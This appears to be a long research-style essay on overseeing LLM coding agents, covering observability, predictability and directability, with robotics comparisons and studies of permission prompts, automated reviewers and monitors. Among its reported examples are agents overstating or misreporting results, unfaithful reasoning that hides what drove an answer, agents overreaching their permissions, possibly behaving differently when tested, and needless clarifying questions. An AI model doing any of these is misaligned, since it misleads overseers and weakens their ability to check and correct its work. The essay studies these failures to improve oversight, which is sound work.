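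Researchers built three tests for monitors. In the first, the monitor compares a program with an incomplete set of requirements and looks for important behaviour that they omit. In the second, the researchers quietly changed what a program does. The third uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to a decision, and the monitor has to identify that decision from the record before the objection.

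Their method organises the record with fixed rules instead of asking a model to summarise it. The rules divide the record into pieces of evidence, each with its source, then group the pieces by activity and link related activities. For a coding session, a group contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. The monitor reads these groups and must cite the evidence for anything it reports.

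Across eight models, this arrangement helped monitors find consequential decisions and the evidence for them better than the original material did in most settings. But on the real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, so an overseer relying on such a monitor would still miss a good deal. The benchmark also doesn't test whether people make better decisions with the monitors' reports, and the evidence from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a reason to check this rather than assume it.

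### Measured signals and generated accounts

The robot operators in the earlier sections mostly looked at measurements. When the virtual hose no longer lined up with the camera picture, for example, IHMC's operator could tell that the robot's estimate of its position had drifted, because the picture did not depend on that estimate. The supervisors in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments also had camera feeds and a map on the same screen as the agent's messages.

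An LLM agent's account of itself is text that the model generates. It is often accurate, but nothing guarantees that it matches the facts. In a pizza-ordering task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants, the agent reported adding three items to the shopping cart, and a participant believed it although the cart in the browser contained two.

A trace mixes measurements with the agent's own comments, and often displays them in the same way. For example, it may show the number of rows that a database returned next to the agent's remark that the number "looks right". An agent's final report can agree with its reasoning and still be wrong, because the same model wrote both and can make the same mistake in each. An overseer can easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Agreement between the report and the database is much stronger evidence.

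A coding agent can be easier to observe than a robot in some ways. A robot walking over rubble leaves an incomplete record of what it touched, whereas software can log every file an agent changes and keep the old version. The overseer of a coding agent may have better measurements than IHMC's operator did, if somebody collects them and puts them where the overseer will look.

### Does reasoning text reflect what drove the action?

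An agent's reasoning text would be valuable to an overseer if it reliably showed why the agent acted, and there is good evidence that it often influences the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. When about 90% of the reasoning was transplanted, the model's preferred action matched the transplanted text in 68.9% of 396 pairs.

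*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for small models handling files. Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file when it used its own reasoning. When the researchers gave it reasoning written for a version of the task in which that file was unlocked, it moved the file in 43 of 114 cases. The reasoning text clearly determined part of the behavior, at least in models of that size.

But reasoning can influence an action and still omit part of its cause. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of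 Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the computations showed that the model had fabricated plausible working to support an answer it already had, which the text did not reveal.

Those models are well behind current ones, so the details of the results may not carry over. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also reports that written reasoning matters more when a problem requires more computation and when a model has been trained specifically to reason. That is mildly reassuring for difficult agent tasks. But a long task also contains many easy decisions, such as which file to skip, and a model may make these without needing to write anything down.

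Similar problems occur outside text-only tasks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), people evaluated a model that explains its driving, and better reasoning did not consistently go with a better path for the car. The paper distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. A developer can train for better performance without getting an honest explanation.

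In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the rate at which agents appeared to act against their own stated conclusions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract those conclusions from the text. A crude text search gave a very different result from asking the agent to mark its decision explicitly, so no single estimate of this rate deserves much weight.

An overseer can learn more from what an agent's reasoning text contains than from what it omits. A stated plan to skip accounts that fail validation gives the overseer something to check, but the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the agent kept every account. This is true even if the agent merely reports its reasoning poorly, and an agent that was deliberately hiding something would be harder to oversee.

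### Reports that overstate the results

Final reports have the same weakness, and people rely on them more because they are short. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents' reports can conceal failures. For example, an agent might invent a new way of training models and report that it nearly matches the best known method, when it achieves only a small part of that method's gain. Someone who read only the report would overrate the work, but measuring the new method's performance separately would reveal the gap.

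A finished paper can also give a misleading impression of progress. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed the engineering but did not make substantial progress on the research questions.

Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on why observability matters. They consider an agent that confidently reports a wrong number worse than one that admits uncertainty, because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

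### What an overseer can use without trusting the agent

Four sources of evidence don't depend on the agent describing itself accurately, provided that the agent can't edit them.

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File changes, as recorded by version-control software | What the agent added, altered or deleted | Whether the change was a good one |
| Logs kept by the software that runs the agent's tools | Which commands ran and what they returned | Anything the agent did outside those tools |
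| Tests that somebody else wrote | Whether the tested behaviour still works | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| External state, such as a shopping cart or a bank balance | What the result is now | How it came about, and what changed elsewhere |

Developers usually trust tests more than they should. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark by making 500 quiet changes to what software did. In one, a program that had scored answers by exact match now accepted answers with a similar meaning, which would change every score it produced. The existing tests passed before and after each change. To detect each change, the researchers had to write a new test, which they could do only because they knew what they had altered.

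None of these signals shows what the agent failed to do. If it never looked for a second source or never opened the folder of disputed accounts, there is no file change to inspect and no log entry. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had searched for and not found. They could check individual facts, but one of them pointed out that this didn't show whether the search was complete.

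The signals also differ in who can understand them. A finance manager who doesn't write code can interpret customer balances without help but will learn little from a list of file changes, even though the list is nearly complete and the balances cover less of what the agent did. When the agent is a better programmer than the overseer, external state will often be the most useful thing to show the overseer, with the logs and file changes kept for someone who can investigate a discrepancy.

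How the overseer gets the evidence also matters. If the manager asks the agent whether the balances match, the answer is just more generated text. The manager needs to open the new billing system and look, or run a comparison that somebody set up before the migration and the agent has no permission to change.

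## Predictability: what the overseer can expect

A finance manager can look in the new billing system to see what an agent has done. To stop a mistake before it happens, the manager needs some idea of what the agent will do next. Johnson and colleagues called this predictability and, for simplicity, used the word for two ideas that other roboticists treat separately.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. They call it legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently work it out from the movement.

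A robot's most predictable movement is not always the one that reveals its goal soonest. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Anyone who knew which cup it was reaching for would expect a straight path, but for much of the way that path would suit either cup. If the hand swings out to one side, an observer can identify the cup sooner, although the movement is less predictable. Robots usually plan short, efficient paths, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out, so a person supervising one may find it hard to tell where it is heading.

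The manager overseeing a migration has both problems. The manager asked for the migration, so they expect certain steps. If the agent then exports the whole customer table, they have to work out whether it is making a backup or sending the data elsewhere.

### A reaching example with numbers

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both ideas into formulas. They assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient, so each path ξ has a cost C(ξ), such as its length. The predictability score is

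predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

where exp is the exponential function. The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises, so the cheapest path is the most predictable.

For legibility, suppose the observer has watched the hand move from its start S to a point Q. Call that movement σ. The probability that the observer gives to a goal G is

P(G | σ) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(σ) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

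- P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to G before the hand moved.
- C(σ) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S.
- Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

A goal loses probability if the movement so far would have been a detour on the way to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G₀, over the whole movement:

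legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G₀ | σ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here σ(t) is the part of the movement the observer has seen by time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger earlier in the movement, such as T − t, where T is the movement's duration.

The formulas can be applied to a robot reaching for one of two cups. The cups are 20 cm apart, and the point midway between them is 50 cm in front of the robot's hand. The observer thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target, and cost is path length in units of 10 cm. The robot's target is the right-hand cup. Its hand can go straight there or curve out to the right first.

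A quarter of the way through the curved movement, the hand is 10 cm to the right and 12.5 cm forward. The right-hand cup is 37.5 cm away and the left-hand one 42.5 cm. Both started at the same distance, so the hand has made half a unit more progress towards the right-hand cup, which gives that cup a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. If the hand later passes through points 15 cm to the right, at 25 and 37.5 cm forward, the probabilities are as follows.

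| Time elapsed | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53% | 62% |
| One half | 59% | 73% |
| Three quarters | 71% | 81% |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for these moments, the legibility score is 0.58 for the straight path and 0.69 for the curved one. The curved path is about 9% longer, which cuts its predictability score by about 36%.

### What people expected robots to do

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moving toward one of two objects by a direct or an exaggerated path.

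Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early, correct guesses, they averaged 6.75 with the exaggerated path and 5.73 with the direct one, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. Others already knew the goal and rated how well the movement matched what they had imagined. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small.

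The ratings for HERB were also unexpected, since people found its direct path no more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it might push against the other object for support. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer. People's beliefs about what LLM agents can do probably vary at least as much.

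Another experiment varied how far the path could depart from the expected one. Moderate exaggeration improved people's guesses about the robot's goal, but more exaggeration brought no further improvement. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. The formula could not account for this because it only compares the goals on its list.

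In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people shared a physical task with a robot. The thesis also extended the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests the wrong goal.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied legibility to whole plans, by having a machine choose actions that help an observer recognise its goal. An LLM agent could do something similar by backing up the customer table in the usual backup folder before touching anything else. But the agent could name any file "backup", whatever the file was for, whereas a hand that swings to the right has at least moved closer to the right-hand cup.

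### Agreements and previews

Johnson and colleagues mention other ways to make a machine predictable, including agreements made in advance and models of the other party, which can be as simple as a screen element whose meaning the operator has learned in training.

For a coding agent, the agreement is often a file of standing instructions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One called this file the most important thing they maintained, and another said that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent". Developers also broke work into small pieces, partly to leave the agent fewer decisions.

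The virtual arm at the DARPA contest showed the operator a pose before the robot moved. The software calculated the joint angles that would put the hand in the chosen place, and the virtual arm turned red if the robot could not reach the pose. The arm's geometry determined the result, so the operator could take red to mean that the pose was out of reach. Green did not guarantee a successful grasp, because the hand could still miss the hose if it was not where the robot's model placed it.

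Unlike a preview, an LLM agent's plan does not guarantee the actions that follow. The model writes the plan first, then generates each action separately, based on the plan and whatever has happened since.

Some previews for agents are closer to the virtual arm. A database can count the rows a deletion would remove, and many programs have a "dry run" mode that lists the changes they would make. These results come from the system the agent is about to change, but they usually cover only the next action. Nobody can preview step 40 if the agent will choose it after seeing the result of step 39.

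### How well a plan forecasts the run

In the experiment by He and colleagues, an agent planned everyday tasks and then carried them out. One task was to make two currency trades. The plan put both trades in a single step, but the software turned each step into one action, so one trade was lost. Every run that used the original plan failed, even when a person could correct the actions one at a time. To foresee this, a reader of the plan also had to know how the software would turn its steps into actions.

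Among groups who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted the three flawed plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted the three correct ones. Their trust therefore gave almost no indication of whether a plan was correct.

A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result either. With a correct plan for a week's trip to Japan, the agent still usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of runs succeeded without human involvement. Letting people step in during execution raised this to 23%. Across all the tasks, plan quality and correct results correlated at 0.40. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and current agents would surely do better on these tasks, but people would still need a way to tell a sound plan from one that only reads well.

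Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the agent's plan even after the work was finished. They treated it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done, and judged the output partly by how good the plan seemed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of how this habit works than of how common it is.

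Some of the same developers had seen agents drift. One described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. That developer now writes detailed specifications before any code, hoping the model will follow them "blindly".

Reminding an agent of its plan during a run can help it follow the plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers keep the plan in front of the agent throughout a run instead of relying on it to remember. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan. Without a plan, agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. The standard plan helped them solve more problems, and periodic reminders reduced plan violations and helped them solve still more.

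However, a poor plan did more harm than no plan. Reminding the agent of its plan makes the plan a better forecast of what the agent will do, because the agent then sticks to the plan even when the plan is wrong. An overseer would presumably want the agent to abandon a bad plan and announce that it had done so.

A high score for following the plan can also miss unplanned actions, which are what an overseer most wants to know about. Under the scoring instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an evaluator judges whether an agent completed each part of its plan by looking at its actions instead of its reasoning text. If the agent openly revises the plan, the evaluator uses the new version. Extra actions don't count against the agent unless they replace or prevent a planned step. This is a reasonable way to measure plan-following, but an agent could finish every planned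 step of a migration, also delete the old backups when that wasn't in the plan, and still get full marks.

### Relying on the agent's record

An overseer could ignore the plan and rely on the agent's past performance instead. This works best when the agent performs consistently, which can be checked in He and colleagues' results. In one group, the agent planned and executed everything without human involvement. All runs of a task started from the same plan, so any differences between them came from the agent's execution. It got the credit card task right in 78% of runs and the television repair booking in 44%.

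It also performed unevenly on tasks that might look similar to a customer. It booked a return flight correctly in 98% of runs, compared with 6% for the trip to Japan. Someone who had watched it book flights all week would have had little reason to expect it to fail on the trip.

Mitchell and colleagues include this kind of unpredictability among the problems of generative AI, whose abilities can appear unplanned and then fail in new ways. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had learned what the agent usually got wrong, which helped when drafting plans with it. A new model could suddenly make some of that knowledge obsolete.

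Even the length of a run can be hard to predict, so someone who leaves has no good way of knowing when to come back. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch errors, although this tended to feel like wasted time.

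A good track record can also make an overseer overconfident about rare failures, much as a random sample of accounts can miss rare errors. A hundred clean runs are weak evidence against a fault that might destroy the company's records once in a thousand migrations.

Test records can also mislead. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may behave differently in deployment than in evaluations. If a model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, its score measures only how it behaves in that situation. Repeating the test would not fix this, because the error isn't random. Hirzel and Jabbarvand also raise the possibility that an agent solves a benchmark problem because its training data contained the answer. Records of real work are less exposed to both problems, but collecting them requires someone to rely on the agent.

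### Facing a stronger chess player

A club player playing a grandmaster can confidently predict the result but not the moves. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a 400-point lead, this is about 0.91.

A club player who could predict every one of a grandmaster's moves could play just as well as the grandmaster. The club player will still guess some moves correctly, such as a standard opening or an obvious recapture, but the guesses are most likely to fail where the grandmaster's extra skill makes a difference.

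Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability formula gives the most efficient path the highest score. That is reasonable for a reaching arm, because anyone can see roughly what the shortest path is, so improving the arm's planning can make it easier to predict. In chess or programming, the observer may be unable to find the most efficient course of action, so improving an agent's programming skill can make it harder for a less skilled overseer to predict.

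A surprising action is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. If the agent migrates the invoices before the customers, it may have got the order wrong or found a way to shorten the downtime. Objecting to every surprise will hold up a lot of good work, but an overseer who gets used to surprises will let errors through.

The overseer could ask the agent to use a conventional method whenever it is nearly as good as the best one. The reaching example involved a similar tradeoff, where a path 9% longer made the goal clearer. This would be a poor tradeoff in a chess game, but in a billing migration an extra hour of computing may well be worthwhile if the company's engineers can then follow the work.

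In a migration, unlike a chess game, somebody first has to say what a successful result would be.

### Predicting results instead of actions

The finance manager can do this even if they can't predict any of the database commands. Before the migration starts, the manager and the agent could agree that it will leave every customer's balance unchanged and take billing offline for no more than 30 minutes. The manager can understand and check both predictions. It is better if the manager proposes some of them, because an agent could choose predictions that are easy to fulfil.

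An overseer who can predict the agent's results may still not know how the agent will achieve them or what else it will change. The agent might fulfil both predictions and also copy the customer records to an outside server. Checking the results at the end is also too late to prevent anything irreversible.

Limits on what the agent may access or change make some of this predictable. If the agent can read the old database but has no permission to change it, the manager knows the old records will survive whatever method the agent uses. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another experimented with agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, because developers "never know" for certain how an agent will behave.

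The list is hard to write. Developers based their precautions on failures they had imagined or already met, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. An agent can also make mistakes within its limits. If it has to write to the new database, it can write the wrong balances there. Several permitted actions can also together produce a forbidden result, as with the raw invoice rows bound for an approved auditor.

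The agent could also give notice before any irreversible step, such as switching off the old system. This would interrupt the manager only a few times, when their attention might matter. But someone or something has to recognise that the step is irreversible. In one example from the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, an agent tidying up after a session could delete saved data the user had asked it to keep. An agent that treats a deletion as routine may not announce it. Software can require notice for whole categories of action, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, without relying on the agent's judgement.

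The overseer can also learn of a mistake too late. If the agent misreads the rules for quarterly customers, each wrong invoice is easy to correct at first, but by the time anyone notices, customers may have paid the invoices and the company may have filed its accounts.

Giving notice of smaller decisions would help the overseer catch more, but it would also demand more of their attention. Pu and colleagues built a panel that sits beside an agent's chat and points out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a study with 16 people, the panel helped them notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. It also increased their mental workload, and suggestions that looked too many steps ahead were particularly tiring. For the billing migration, a warning an hour before the old system goes offline is probably more useful than constant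 updates on small decisions, provided the manager can postpone the switch.

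## Directability: how the overseer can change what happens

Postponing the switch to a new billing system is one example of directability. An overseer can direct an agent before it starts, while it works and after it has acted, and each requires something different.

| When | Means of direction | Example from the migration | What it demands of the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Goal and limits | No balance may change, and the old database stays read-only | Knowing what they want and what must not happen |
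| Before the run | Changes to the plan | Move the switch until after the invoices go out | Reading the plan and noticing what is missing |
| Before an action | Approval prompt | Allow or refuse one command | Understanding the action while the work waits |
| During the run | Pausing and redirecting | Stop, and treat quarterly customers separately | Noticing in time and having something better to suggest |
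| After an action | Undoing | Restore yesterday's records | Finding the damage before anything else depends on it |

The undersea robot arm froze when its operator pressed a button, but stopping an AI agent can be harder. A database migration that stops halfway may leave some customers in the old database and some in the new one, so somebody has to decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

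### When people step in

Much of the evidence on how people use these controls comes from Anthropic, which is studying its own product and benefits if customers trust that product to run alone. Its February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

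Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked. The figures also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

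*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to intervene mainly to get what they wanted, and less often to prevent harm. A finance manager could notice some misunderstandings of the task but would rarely recognise an overcomplicated approach.

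Knowing the subject also seems to help people rescue a run that is going badly. Anthropic found that among Claude Code sessions that hit trouble, 4% reached verified success when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 15% when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise meant command of the task, so an accountant who can't program could count as an expert on an accounting task. A model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so some of the gap may come from how it rated them.

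### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they review requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative. The testers worked on a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

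The article also gives the number of disagreements, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a tester had checked everything the automated reviewer allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, so they were a poor backup.

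Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the likely cause with two imaginary reviewing systems, one that sends a person five actions a day to review and one that sends five hundred. Each routine request uses up some of the attention that the dangerous one needs, so the second system may be less safe even though it looks safer. The paper supports this with modelling and did not test people.

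The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, since a mistake would not harm them, but 13.6% is still very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Other evidence also suggests that developers approve many requests without close review. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely, so they were not making up for the extra autonomy with closer review.

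Fatigue is not the only reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it collected. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" is allowing whatever that script does.

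People do better when the prompt describes something they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The prompts described each action in plain language.

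| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 60% | 18 | 40% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the person | 54% | 10 | 46% |
| Standing rules the person had set | 40% | 11 | 67% |

A 60% catch rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but short sessions and frequent overreach probably kept people alert. In the middle row, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, and people approved almost half of them, so flagging the right action doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it.

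Standing rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller may be glad to have a $12 insurance policy they never requested. Yan also assigned all of the last participants to the group with standing rules, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

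### What an automated reviewer cannot judge

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. It lets some actions through unchecked, including edits to files inside the project. The classifier checks the rest quickly, leaning towards blocking, then reviews anything it flagged at greater length.

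Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, because it found something that looked like approval and didn't check how far it extended. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a way to reword the classifier's instructions that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

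Vague authorization is therefore a harder test than a plainly dangerous command. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built 128 prompts in which the user's intent is clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage is not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing of auto mode found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the 89% in its own experiment came from clearly dangerous commands and is not a reliable guide to the rate for ambiguous ones.

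A reviewer may also be unable to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. The command runs whatever instructions the project contains, so in one project it deletes only those files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

A system called Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and holds back the result. A second model reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep or discard the changes. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

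| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects stopped slightly more harm than observing them, but it also blocked most of the harmless work. With auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in this test. Auto mode ran with a substitute for Anthropic's own classifier model, however, so that figure does not measure the commercial product.

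In one task, the user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command would also have deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. A finance manager could have understood that warning without reading code.

Even a reviewer that observes every effect has no access to facts that nobody wrote down, such as a promise the manager made to a customer over the phone.

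### Harmless steps that add up

A reviewer who judges one action at a time can approve every step of a sequence that the user would have refused as a whole, such as sending an approved auditor a file built from private invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 69 of 80 violations of this kind when it kept a record of earlier steps, but only 16 without that record. A person answering isolated prompts may remember some of what they approved earlier, but fifty prompts and an hour later, they probably won't connect those approvals with the file on the screen.

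The monitor also relied on a comparison with what the user had forbidden. Without it, the monitor caught 30 of the 80 violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. An overseer who states a limit at the start, such as sending only summary totals, can therefore improve later checks, including automated ones.

When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 52 without blocking. It completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs with blocking and 104 without. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the cases it can and sending a person those where the record is incomplete, with a statement of what is missing. That would use the person's attention sparingly, but the person would still have to be able to supply the missing information.

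### Moving judgement to the plan

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. One reason may be that a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives people the least information.

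Plans also let a less competent overseer use what they know. The finance manager can't judge a database command but can see that the plan would take billing offline on the day invoices go out. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues seem to want to keep the planning for themselves. Only 34% gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

But a high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans, since many rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans almost as much as sound ones. Reviewing plans is a good way for overseers to say what they want, but it is much less reliable for finding technical faults.

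Approving a plan also does not settle every later action. For the migration, the most sensible arrangement is probably to have the manager set the plan and its limits, let software check each command against them, and bring the manager back for the few irreversible steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

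However, after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action. The user then starts getting prompts when the agent is already having trouble, and may not have been following its work.

### Undoing

An action needs much less checking beforehand if the overseer can easily reverse it. Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of actions taken through its public API. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions would still take about eight irreversible ones. A model made this estimate from single actions, so the estimate can't account for actions that are hard to reverse only in combination.

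Undoing a change also depends on someone deciding to undo it. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with a system that shows an agent its changes after each command and leaves the agent to reverse the bad ones. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when a separate reviewer decided before the change became final.

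On another set of tasks, undoing left slightly more harm than having no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), though the difference could easily be chance. But some of those tasks involved leaking passwords or keys, which nobody can take back once they have left the machine. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network while it tests a command. That only works for commands that can run without the network, so it can't test a bank transfer this way.

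*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. A message such as "you can restore these records for 30 days" would help overseers who don't understand the command judge how much care to take. The software has to verify that the message is true, though, because a backup that nobody has ever restored is weak grounds for letting an agent delete the original.

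### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent can also let the overseer direct it by asking them a question. If it asks about things it could have worked out, it wastes the overseer's attention. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that were told to send the draft addressed to Sam and asked which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. Four models asked needlessly on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests, and a fifth model did so on about 36%.

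These results come from small models on a toy task, and the researchers chose models that had this fault, so the figures don't describe agents in general. When the researchers looked for causes, they found that in four of the five models, the internal computations correctly represented the request as clear, but the model asked anyway. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the simulated overseer's burden. A related fault, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered, disappeared when the software showed the agent its own previous question.

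Other studies find that models ask for too little clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test of ten language models in which this problem grew as conversations went on, and another test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting models to ask was not enough, because they then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help.

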